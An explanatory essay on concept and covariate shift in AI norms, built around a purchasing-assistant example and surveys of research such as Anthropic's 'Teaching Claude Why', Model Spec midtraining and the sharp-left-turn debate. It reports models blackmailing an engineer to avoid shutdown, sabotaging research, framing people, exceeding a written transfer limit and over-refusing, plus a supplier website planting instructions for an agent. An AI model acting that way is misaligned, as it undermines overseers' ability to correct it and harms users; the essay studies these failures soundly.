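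The purchasing assistant should sign a $6,000 supplier contract if a note says the manager has approved it, and ask if there is no note. Both answers follow from the company's one rule, because the approval is part of the situation. Likewise, the correct behaviour in AgentBoundary differs between versions of a task because the facts about authorisation differ, and an agent may discover those facts only halfway through. Yang and colleagues conclude that current systems respond largely to how risky a task looks.

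A system could also fail a permitted task because it lacks the skill, so each family includes an ordinary version with similar demands. In 16 of the 17 configurations, the most common failure was handling the forbidden task correctly but failing its permitted counterpart. A language model simulated the tools, and automatic judges scored the results. Human scores on a four-point scale were within one point of the judges' scores in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for risk.

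Yang and colleagues then trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what has happened in the task so far. On average across ten configurations, it raised the completion rate for permitted tasks that looked risky by 18.2 percentage points and the blocking rate for disguised forbidden tasks by 5.4. The add-on changed neither the norms nor the underlying model. The agents evidently already had enough information to do better, so at least part of the problem was in the rules they had learned.

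### Longer tasks

In a long task, an agent's earlier steps determine much of the situation it faces later. An assistant that spends a day renegotiating supplier contracts will face offers, deadlines and half-finished agreements that were not in its instructions. It also has more chances to do something wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and gave users more visibility and control. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour. The failures appeared late, as mistakes do in the halving algorithm's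 worst case. Adding tests based on cases from the new situations is the natural response to covariate shift.

### Why chat training stopped being enough for Claude

Anthropic has published a detailed diagnosis of this kind of failure. In 2025 it placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that some, including its own Claude 4 models, would do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

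Anthropic's researchers now think Claude 4's blackmail behavior came largely from a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of the safety data was ordinary chat without tools, which was enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not once the models worked as agents. The norm against blackmail had not changed, but the models now faced more situations for which their training gave little guidance.

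Several results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its safety training were tied to the Claude character in familiar settings. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour even when the rest of the training stayed the same. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, reduced it more, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning were the cause.

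The researchers then compared kinds of training data by averaging the model's rate of misbehaviour over three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Amount, in tokens (short pieces of text) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
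| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a larger amount | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the correct behaviour in a situation close to the tests, but they had little effect. The examples in the third row showed the same behaviour along with the reasons for it. Both sets were valid corrections, but the model learned much more from the one with reasons.

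In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training data look quite different from the tests. Training on these data still matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues give the resulting misbehaviour rate as zero in their summary. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. To produce the data, Claude wrote an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

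Training a model on near-copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic did not train this way.

The effects of training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also carried over to unseen cases. None of this material was about the test scenarios, but in one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

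Anthropic also made a small change to existing chat-based safety exercises. It left the users' requests as they were and added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved faster on the agent tests, by a small but significant margin. Widening the mix of situations in training helped even though the correct behaviour stayed the same.

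Anthropic tested its own models with its own tests, and it can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they don't cover. It also made many other changes between Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence than the improvement in its released models. The researchers don't fully understand why some kinds of data work better than others, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Their account is still the clearest example of corrections that remained valid but didn't cover new uses of the system.

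### Valid corrections that a system doesn't follow

A system's learned rule determines whether it follows a valid correction and whether it applies the same principle elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two systems can generalise differently from the same corrections. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different model spec, a statement of how a model should behave. Both specs called for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things.

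The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples were correct under both specs, so they couldn't determine which value the model would apply elsewhere.

The purchasing assistant could have the same problem. For web orders, the price on the page is the total cost, so "ask if the total is $500 or more" and "ask if the price shown is $500 or more" agree on every correction in the file, and the halving algorithm would keep both rules on its list. Then a supplier offers a contract at $40 a month for two years. The total is $960, so the company's rule requires approval, but an assistant that has learned the second rule signs without asking. Every old correction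 is still valid, and the assistant has followed all of them.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a problem like the one Anthropic had found in Claude. They tested models acting as company email agents that learn they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Training on both the spec documents and simple one-turn conversations cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Either kind of training alone left the rate much higher. Another method, which trained on conversations that included the model's reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough data, that method matched the combined training on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may help less when developers have plenty of examples.

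The wording of the norms also mattered. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the reasons for them, and one added detailed sub-rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the reasons. This fits Anthropic's result, although the two projects shared some researchers and used similar tests.

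Developers also keep training systems after they have corrected them, and later training could make a system stop following its corrections. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, measured this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks for agents. Most of the tasks are legitimate but risky, such as increasing a patient's medication when the request gives no dose. He trained four small open models for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on tasks they hadn't trained on. His measure of persistence is

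persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

On average, 84% of the safety gains survived later helpfulness training, with a range of 64% to 105% across individual models and settings. In the opposite order, almost none of the helpfulness gains survived later safety training, with averages of 11% and 4% for the two training settings.

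Earlier studies of chat models had generally found that safety training is fragile and that even harmless further training can weaken it. Plaut regards his result as a new case that doesn't contradict them, because his tasks mostly call for care in carrying out a legitimate request. He used only one benchmark and one training method, and he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak. All the open models he tested scored poorly on safety before he trained them, because they tended to act at the first opportunity without looking for missing information. This is another sign that developers' existing safety training doesn't carry over well to agents.

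The 84% measures how well models keep following what they have learned. Neither the tasks nor the standards for judging them changed between the two rounds of training, so even if persistence had been zero, every safety correction would still have been valid, and a developer would have needed to teach the same corrections again.

### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether alignment in much more capable systems will carry over to new situations as well as their abilities do. A system is aligned here if it pursues what its developers intend.

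In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that growing capability won't mostly produce new situations under unchanged norms. He wrote that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies countless facts about adding things up. Systems therefore tend to converge on general ability, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones that developers want. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will extend quickly to fields far from its training, but its good behaviour will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

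In his example, a fictional company trains an AI to let its operators remove it from games, and the training appears to work. After the turn, the AI starts to resist shutdown because it would interfere with whatever the AI is trying to do. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Humans became intelligent enough to understand that, but they still invented condoms. He also said in advance that a model's skill at answering moral questions would not reassure him, because a system can learn such answers without adopting the goals behind them.

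Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI development. He argues that nearly everything animals learned was lost when they died, so humans gained suddenly when they began to pass knowledge on through culture. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, he says, so they can't make a similar gain by starting to keep it. He also denies that ancient and modern humans resemble one trained system in two environments. Because people learn throughout their lives, he compares the two groups to separate training runs on different data.

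Pope expects alignment methods to survive most advances in capability. He listed eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and proposed picking one from each list to see whether the advance weakens the method. He expected no pair to seriously conflict, although some would need adjustment. He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, and he thought AIs that refine their own training data would be riskier. Plaut's experiment is close to Pope's test, and so is Anthropic's finding that its improvements survived reinforcement learning. Both results support Pope's view, though only for modest changes in capability.

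In 2024, Beren Millidge argued that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. According to Byrnes's review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Millidge's main point is that it is usually easier to work out what people want than how to achieve it. For example, nearly everyone opposes making a super-plague, though few people know how to make one. A system could therefore learn the correct behaviour for situations it can't yet bring about.

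Steven Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of autonomy. He agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and instead imagines a designer who gives humans their basic drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and comes back today. She finds video games, ice cream and hormonal birth control. Humans created these new options, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. An AI that could come up with ideas, judge them and keep building on the good ones would repeatedly do the same. Experiments would correct its false beliefs, but nothing similar would correct its values.

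He considers several reasons for optimism. People might stay involved at every step and say what they want as new options appear. The AI's good motives might last. Engineers have tools that the designer in his story lacked, such as ways to inspect a system's internal workings. He finds none of these fully convincing and leans towards pessimism. He also holds that experiments on the models available when he wrote couldn't settle the question, because those models couldn't yet learn in this open-ended way.

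All four are arguing about how the learned rule, h, behaves in new situations. Soares predicts that h(x) will move away from f(x) as the system reaches unfamiliar situations, and Pope expects it to stay close. Millidge claims that f is easier to learn than the skills needed to reach those situations. Byrnes adds that the system will keep changing P(x). None of their arguments requires f to change. Soares's argument requires f to stay the same, because an AI that resists shutdown counts as a failure only if letting people shut it down is still correct.

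The experiments partly support both sides. The cheese example fits Soares's view that good behaviour in training doesn't determine a system's goals. But Li and colleagues could steer the result with documents that explained the reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour in unfamiliar tests with small amounts of well-chosen data. These results are closer to the ordinary engineering that Pope expects. In every case, though, the researchers could observe the failures and retrain the model, whereas Soares and Byrnes worry mainly about systems that developers may not be able to correct in time.

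Byrnes mentions one proposal in which the standard itself would change. Developers could give AIs social and moral drives that people are happy with, then define "good" as whatever those AIs come to want after learning and reflection. He compares this to how people entrust the future to the next generation, and calls it a cop-out. Under that definition, a past correction would stop applying whenever the AIs, on reflection, wanted something different, even if no person had decided to revise the norm.

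## When norms are revised, how much of the correct behaviour changes?

When the purchasing company raises its threshold from $500 to $800, the correct behaviour changes for a fifth of its requests and stays the same for the rest. Other revisions change much less, and some change only the wording. One can measure a revision by the share of requests whose correct answer changes:

R = Σ P(x) · [f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)]

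The sum runs over the situations that the old norms already covered. For the higher threshold, R is 0.2. Helmbold and Long's Δ is an upper limit on the same quantity from one case to the next. R depends on the mix of situations as well as on the rule, so a company that seldom buys anything between $500 and $799 could make the same revision with R close to zero.

### Reversals, additions and clarifications

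A *reversal* changes the correct answer for a situation that already had one, as the higher threshold does for the $620 chair. An *addition* supplies an answer for a situation that no one had ruled on. Suppose the company's rules only cover spending, and suppliers start offering the assistant free trials that require company data. A new rule to ask before accepting a free trial is an addition. A *clarification* states an existing answer more clearly. If managers have always counted delivery charges towards the $500, writing "including delivery" into the rule is a clarification.

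Only reversals are concept shift, because only they make R greater than zero. Additions and clarifications leave past corrections valid, though they may require the system to behave differently. For example, an assistant that has been accepting free trials must now stop, but no manager ever told it that accepting them was right.

A revision is a reversal if the new wording changes the answer in a case that someone has already settled. The same words can therefore be a clarification in one company and a reversal in another. If a manager once told the assistant to buy a $480 desk with $40 delivery without asking, then the words "including delivery" reverse that ruling, even if the company calls them a clarification.

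### OpenAI's move away from hard refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train the models in ChatGPT to handle risky requests. Depending on the user's intent, a model learned to "either fully comply or outright refuse". This worked well against openly malicious requests but badly when the intent was unclear, and in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker.

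With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method that focuses on the safety of the answer. The model should be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which often means giving a partial answer. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building a bomb.

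Corrections about plainly harmless requests still apply after this change, as do corrections that taught a model not to help someone who has announced a crime. The corrections that no longer apply concern requests with both good and bad uses. If a trainer marked "refuse" for a biology question that has a safe general answer, the correct behaviour is now to give that answer. Conversely, a trainer who marked "comply" because the user seemed to be a student may have approved details that the model should now leave out.

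How many corrections no longer apply also depends on what the trainers wrote down. The correction "refuse" no longer applies to the biology question, but "don't give the quantities" may still be right. A record that allows only "comply" and "refuse" cannot express the new correct behaviour.

OpenAI arguably didn't revise a norm here. It may always have wanted its models to help as much as was safe and used hard refusals as a crude way of teaching that, which would make the old refusals wrong from the start. Yuan and colleagues present a training method, which supports this reading, but OpenAI also changed its published norms to match. Either way, the refusals in the file are no longer good examples.

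### Dated changes in the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions to the spec by date, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the October 2026 revision. Several of the changes belong to more than one kind.

| Date | Old norm | New norm | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
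| September 2025 | No specific principles for agents that take actions | Act "within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" and prefer reversible steps | Addition |
| September 2025 | "Platform" rules have the same authority as system messages, which carry instructions for a particular conversation | "Root" rules rank above system messages | Reversal where a system message used to prevail over a platform rule |
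| October 2025 | Less explicit about instructions that appear in a tool's output | Such output may have "implicit authority" if this fits what the user wants | Clarification, according to OpenAI |
| December 2025 | General safety rules for all users | Extra principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Addition, with reversals where the general rules had allowed more |
| October 2026 | Detailed guidance on style | Most of it removed, so that style follows the user's preferences | Reversal for users who want something else |
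| October 2026 | "The assistant" | "GPT" | Clarification |

OpenAI introduced its principles for agents with ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and explained that its models were moving beyond chat. Greater capability therefore changed the norms, but mostly by adding rules for new situations. The agent principles did not invalidate any corrections about answering questions in chat, but the same update did invalidate some because it also replaced the old style of refusal with safe completions.

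The change to tool outputs could void more corrections than its label suggests. Suppose a manager once told the assistant to ignore any instructions on suppliers' websites, and one supplier's website has an instruction to send orders for more than 20 chairs to the trade desk. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the assistant may now follow that instruction because it helps with what the user asked for. The manager's correction no longer applies to it, but would still apply to an instruction to buy an expensive warranty.

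The rules for teenagers require the model to refuse violent immersive role-play, among other things. If a trainer approved such a role-play under the general rules, the approval may still be valid for adults. But if the record doesn't include the user's age, nobody can tell whether the new rules void the approval.

Removing a rule can also reverse the correct behaviour. If the old guidance called for short paragraphs, a correction that shortened a long one was valid for every user. Once that rule is removed, the same correction is wrong for a user who prefers long paragraphs. According to Infobae, OpenAI kept some firmer standards, such as treating questions objectively.

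The same revision also made controlling side effects a "user-level" principle. That level is near the bottom of OpenAI's order of authority, alongside users' own instructions, so a user can presumably waive the principle. The correction "Tell the user before you delete files" would still apply unless the user has said this is unnecessary. OpenAI's release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to "some behavioral defaults" but does not list them.

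The revision as a whole is probably smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance in hard cases. Such examples are clarifications in the strict sense, since they leave R at zero, but they may clarify little.

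### Are the principles stable?

One might conclude that principles hardly change and that revisions mostly adjust how people apply them. OpenAI describes its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec in roughly this way. The revision reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care), which OpenAI maintains were already in the old version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the emphasis on values to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Principles are thus supposed to help with covariate shift.

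Anthropic made a similar choice in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) quotes the constitution's argument that rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment "can adapt to novel situations". A move from rules to judgment voids a correction only if the rule, applied rigidly, gave an answer that good judgment would reject. Suppose the office floods at 3 a.m., the assistant can order a $520 pump, and no manager is awake. Under the rule, it must ask and wait. Under a norm that favours judgment, it should perhaps buy the pump and report the purchase in the morning. A correction that told it to wait in this case would be void, while the one about the $620 chair would stand. A norm that favours judgment doesn't list its exceptions, so nobody can calculate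 R by comparing the old and new texts.

The documented revisions give the view some support. Avoiding harm was a reason for refusing the biology question, and it is still a reason for leaving out the dangerous details. The principles for teenagers build on the general safety rules. But this stability did not keep the individual corrections valid, because a file of corrections records specific cases rather than the principles behind them. The company could say that it has always wanted "sensible oversight of spending", and the note about the $620 chair would still be void.

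Broad principles can also be made to fit almost any revision. In the United States, banks commonly required a married woman to get her husband's signature before they would lend to her, until a federal law banned such discrimination in 1974. One could describe this as a new application of an old principle, that banks should lend to people who will repay, or as a new principle, that wives have the same financial standing as husbands. Whether the principle changed depends partly on how generally one states it, but under either description the correct answer changed, and every instruction to ask for the husband's signature became void.

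The *Model Spec* is limited evidence, since it covers one company over about a year and OpenAI is judging its own consistency. Only two of the three goals in the 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), empowering users and preventing serious harm, correspond closely to values in the 2026 list. The third, protecting the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, has no close counterpart there, although it may well remain a goal of the company.

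Principles are more useful when people record them alongside the cases. If the note on the chair reads "ask first, because a manager should see any large commitment", someone reviewing the file after the revision knows that whether the note still applies depends on what now counts as large. Without the reason, the reviewer has to guess why the manager objected. This benefit is separate from the one in Anthropic's experiments, where adding reasons made corrections carry over better to new situations.

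### Gradual change in a society's values

The 1974 law has a specific date, but the attitudes behind it changed gradually. A society's values can change for years without anyone announcing a revision, and each year a few more past corrections stop applying. This is gradual concept shift, and an assistant that has learned from its user's past may not only fall behind but also hold the user back.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this. Each simulated person has a personal AI assistant, and lists of numbers represent three things:

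- E, the values that currently work best in the person's society
- V, the values that the person holds
- M, the assistant's estimate of the person's values

E moves on its own, in small random steps or in occasional large jumps, which the researchers call shocks. At each step the assistant updates its estimate by moving part of the way towards the person's current values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

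The learning rate λ sets how much weight the assistant gives to the latest observation. With λ = 0.1, that observation counts for a tenth of the new estimate, and earlier ones make up the rest. M therefore works much like a file of corrections in which older entries slowly lose weight.

The person's values then change for four reasons. They fluctuate at random, they move towards the average of the person's social contacts, they move towards E as the person learns what works, and they move towards M because the assistant influences the person. The last two are

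learning = w · (E − V)  and  assistant's pull = α · (M − V)

The paper calls α "alignment strength", though it acknowledges that the term is unusual and that α could be seen as a type of AI influence. The name is debatable because a system could follow a person's values closely without influencing that person.

Suppose E moves at a constant speed v, and leave out social contacts and random fluctuations. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind. M has to gain v at every step by closing a fraction λ of its distance to V, so it stays v/λ behind V. The assistant therefore pulls the person backwards by α · v/λ at every step. The person's learning must make up for that pull and also supply the forward speed v, so

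E − V = (v/w) · (1 + α/λ)

Dividing by v gives the person's delay in steps. With the researchers' default value of w = 0.05, the delays are as follows.

| Assistant's pull α | Assistant's learning rate λ | Person's delay behind society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

Without an assistant, people lag by 20 steps. An assistant with the default settings doubles that lag, and a more influential one makes it much longer unless it also learns faster. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under constant drift, the combined error of person and assistant always rises with α, the strength of the assistant's influence, so any fixed level of influence adds error.

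The person has little reason to notice. In the model, people use the assistant less when its estimate differs from their own values, but that difference is v/λ, which does not depend on α. At the default drift speed of 0.002, the person would still use the assistant 99.8% of the time if the drift always went in one direction. The researchers call this a trust trap, because the person and the assistant agree while both fall behind. The trap is harder to escape if the assistant hides the difference by flattering the person.

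They then simulated 1,000 people with assistants, normally for 10,000 steps. As α rose, people's values ended up further from the ones that worked best. People also took longer to recover from a sudden shock when the assistant's pull was stronger, and recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In one run with a very large shock at step 30, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with α = 0.5 was still far behind when the run ended at step 150, and people were still using their assistants heavily.

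This is what they mean by *value lock-in*, though in the basic model it is a long delay rather than a permanent state. If society's values stop moving, the assistant's estimate eventually catches up with the person and its pull disappears. At the default rates and without social contacts, the remaining distance halves about every 14 steps with no assistant, every 30 steps with α = 0.1 and every 90 steps with α = 0.5. A run that ends 120 steps after the shock is too short to show the α = 0.5 population recovering.

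Lock-in can have a more lasting effect if institutions follow what people believe. In an extended version of the model, outside pressure, such as new technology, moves E, but people's average values hold it back. If E responds to people as fast as people respond to E, society's norms move at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce, even without an assistant's influence. With α = λ, they move at a third of the speed that outside pressure alone would produce. Past corrections would then stay valid for longer, but partly because the systems that learned from them were slowing the change.

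The proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence and learn faster when the person's values are far from E. In the simulations this worked after a shock, whereas reducing the influence alone left the assistant with an old estimate that pulled the person back later. But a real assistant can't measure the distance to E, and the researchers acknowledge that it would need a substitute. Rapid updating could also make the assistant's behaviour swing back and forth. The model understates the value of a long memory because the assistant in it observes the person's values exactly. A real assistant sees only imperfect signs of them and would gain something by averaging over more of the past, as in the trade-off that Hanneke and colleagues studied.

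All of these results come from equations and simulated people. The researchers cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, including one where short conversations cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months. These experiments are evidence that AI systems can influence people, but they don't show that assistants hold people to their earlier values. The model also assumes that society always moves in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if a society were abandoning protections for human rights, an assistant that anchored people to their old values might do some good.

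### Giving the system the policy as text

A system that learned its norms through training needs more training when they change. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. An operator can avoid some of this delay by giving the system the current policy as text each time it acts. Operators of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from 2025, do this by supplying a written policy together with the material to judge.

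The system's behaviour is then h(x, p), where p is the text of the policy. When the company raises its threshold, it changes "$500" to "$800" in p and leaves the model unchanged. All the reversals, additions and clarifications take effect with the next request. This works because the text supplies information that the request lacks.

A written policy still leaves room for interpretation. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes tests in which a grader model decides whether an answer complies with the Model Spec. The grader was more accurate when researchers added a short note on what compliance meant in the particular case, such as that the ideal response is a single haiku and nothing else, even though the Spec should in theory be enough. Such a note works much like a correction, so a file of valid corrections remains useful even when the system is given the policy.

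A system may also read the policy and break it, as the models in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank did when they exceeded a written transfer limit.

Systems do much worse when they have to work out a norm that nobody states. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model in a debate with two others that shared one of 48 hidden rules. The rules were arbitrary, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with "brimble", so that the newcomer couldn't know them from training. If it broke the rule, the others answered "No response." and it lost the benefit of their reasoning. A newcomer that could look back only over its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a frontier model.

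Adding a component to infer the rule helped, but the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model. The systems also copied habits unrelated to the rule. When the real norm was to include a certain symbol, one system inferred that it also had to use a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Some of this copying continued despite penalties.

Following "write more than 400 words" is easy for a system that has the instruction, so these failures show how much it helps to announce a change, but not how well a system follows a written policy that contradicts its training. The assistant would face that contradiction if it had learned from hundreds of corrections to ask at $500 and then received a policy that says $800. The bank's limit doesn't test this either, because nobody had first trained the models on a different limit. Until someone measures this for a particular system,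 a company that changes only the text can't assume that the old corrections no longer affect the system's behaviour.

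## Can the same change count as both kinds of shift?

Yes, because the classification depends on what one includes in the situation. If a fact that affects the correct answer is left out, a change in that fact looks like a change in the target, which is concept shift. Once the fact is included, the target may turn out to have stayed the same while the situations changed, which is covariate shift.

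Suppose the company's policy had required the assistant to ask before spending 1% or more of the buying department's monthly budget, rather than a fixed dollar amount. Every department that uses the assistant has $50,000 a month, so in practice the threshold is $500. The assistant sees prices but not budgets. Then a department with $80,000 a month starts using it and soon places half of the $620 orders. That department's threshold is $800, so the assistant should place its $620 orders without asking. A $620 order used to require approval every time and now requires it half the time, although the policy hasn't changed.

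### Hidden contexts

*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) studies missing facts of this kind. It points out that "mild" weather means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. It also describes a system that learned when to move work off an overloaded computer in a cluster. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, such as how often it used the disk, but the system had data only on queue lengths. The same queue lengths could therefore indicate overload at one time and not at another.

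If c is the hidden context, the probability that y is correct in situation x is

P(y|x) = Σ P(c|x) · P(y|x, c)

The sum runs over all contexts. In the budget example, the probability that asking is correct for a $620 order stays at 1 for a department with a $50,000 budget and at 0 for one with $80,000. The change in the mix of budgets alone lowers P(ask|$620) from 1 to 0.5. This is concept shift for an assistant that sees only the price, and covariate shift for one that also sees the budget. Concept shift can therefore happen even when no norm has been revised.

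The same thing happens with classifiers. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a model trained on the general population to predict heart disease from features such as obesity, then used on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre, where the link between obesity and heart disease is different. If smoking is the only unrecorded factor that differs, adding it to the input leaves only covariate shift. *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports that a single hidden factor can also produce covariate, label and concept shift at once, and that even an indirect indicator of the factor helps.

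The classification matters because it suggests a remedy. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), the researchers trained a model on data from West Virginia, deliberately leaving out people's education level, and tested it in Maryland. Much of the loss in performance appeared to come from a change in P(Y|X), which would suggest collecting new labelled data in Maryland. The researchers suggest looking for a missing feature first, since adding one is often cheaper and also improves the model in general.

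The purchasing company can easily fix this by recording the budget with each correction. Without that record, "ask about the $620 chair" and "buy the $620 desk" seem to contradict each other, though both are valid given their budgets.

A learner can adapt to changes in a hidden context even when nobody can identify that context. Widmer and Kubat built a family of algorithms that learn only from a window of recent examples. One of them cuts the window by 20% when it detects signs of a change, such as a sharp drop in accuracy. Another also stores its old rules and tries them again when it detects a possible change, in case an earlier context has returned. *Extracting Hidden Context* describes a different method, which sorts an existing record into stable contexts and finds the rule that held in each. If an earlier context returns, a correction that no longer applies may become useful again,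 so a company has reason to archive such corrections instead of deleting them.

### A request that becomes dangerous

Hidden contexts can also be facts about the wider world. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same help could now make it more dangerous. On a cautious view, the system should no longer provide that help.

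The norm against helping with serious harm and the wording of the request stay the same, but a fact about the world has changed. If the system can learn of the pathogen, say from a search tool or an updated list in its instructions, the request arrives in a new situation and the change is covariate shift. If the system cannot learn of it, the situation is the same as before but the correct answer is different, so the change is concept shift.

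Großmann also thinks people should judge alignment by what was knowable at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. By that standard, even if the pathogen already existed unnoticed when the system first helped, the trainer was right to approve the help, and the approval still holds for a world with no known pathogen of this kind. If facts unknowable at the time could make the help wrong, nobody could ever confirm that a correction was valid, and a file of corrections would be unusable.

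He uses the example to argue that human values do not give AI systems a single, fixed target, but he distinguishes it from cases where social norms change. That distinction seems right, because the correct answer can change without anyone changing their mind about harm. Someone may still have to decide how similar two interactions must be before the system should refuse, and if the old norm does not specify that, the new fact alone won't determine the answer.

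### Answers that depend on ability

Some norms refer to what the system itself can do. A common one is to answer a question only if the answer is likely enough to be right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, express this as a score. For a confidence threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the system has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

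p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

The model should therefore answer when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold τ. If τ is 75%, a model that has a 60% chance of getting a question right should say that it doesn't know. If further training raises that chance to 90%, it should answer. The correct behaviour has changed even though the question and the rule are the same.

This raises an objection to the claim that growing capability mostly produces covariate shift. If a system's own improvement can change the correct answer to the same question, then capability growth changes the target directly.

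The problem affects a standard way of training models to say "I don't know". Developers ask a model a set of questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and train it on the result. But the model's knowledge changes during that training. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B some further training on questions it already answered well. Among multiple-choice questions where the model had given the right answer a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%, though not necessarily above 50%. Some of the "I don't know" labels can therefore go out of date while the model is still learning from them.

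Zhu and colleagues consider this one of two reasons why such training makes models refuse too much. The other is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. In one case they cite, the standard method cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45% to 29%. Their own method includes a trial training run, after which they drop the "I don't know" examples on which the model improved.

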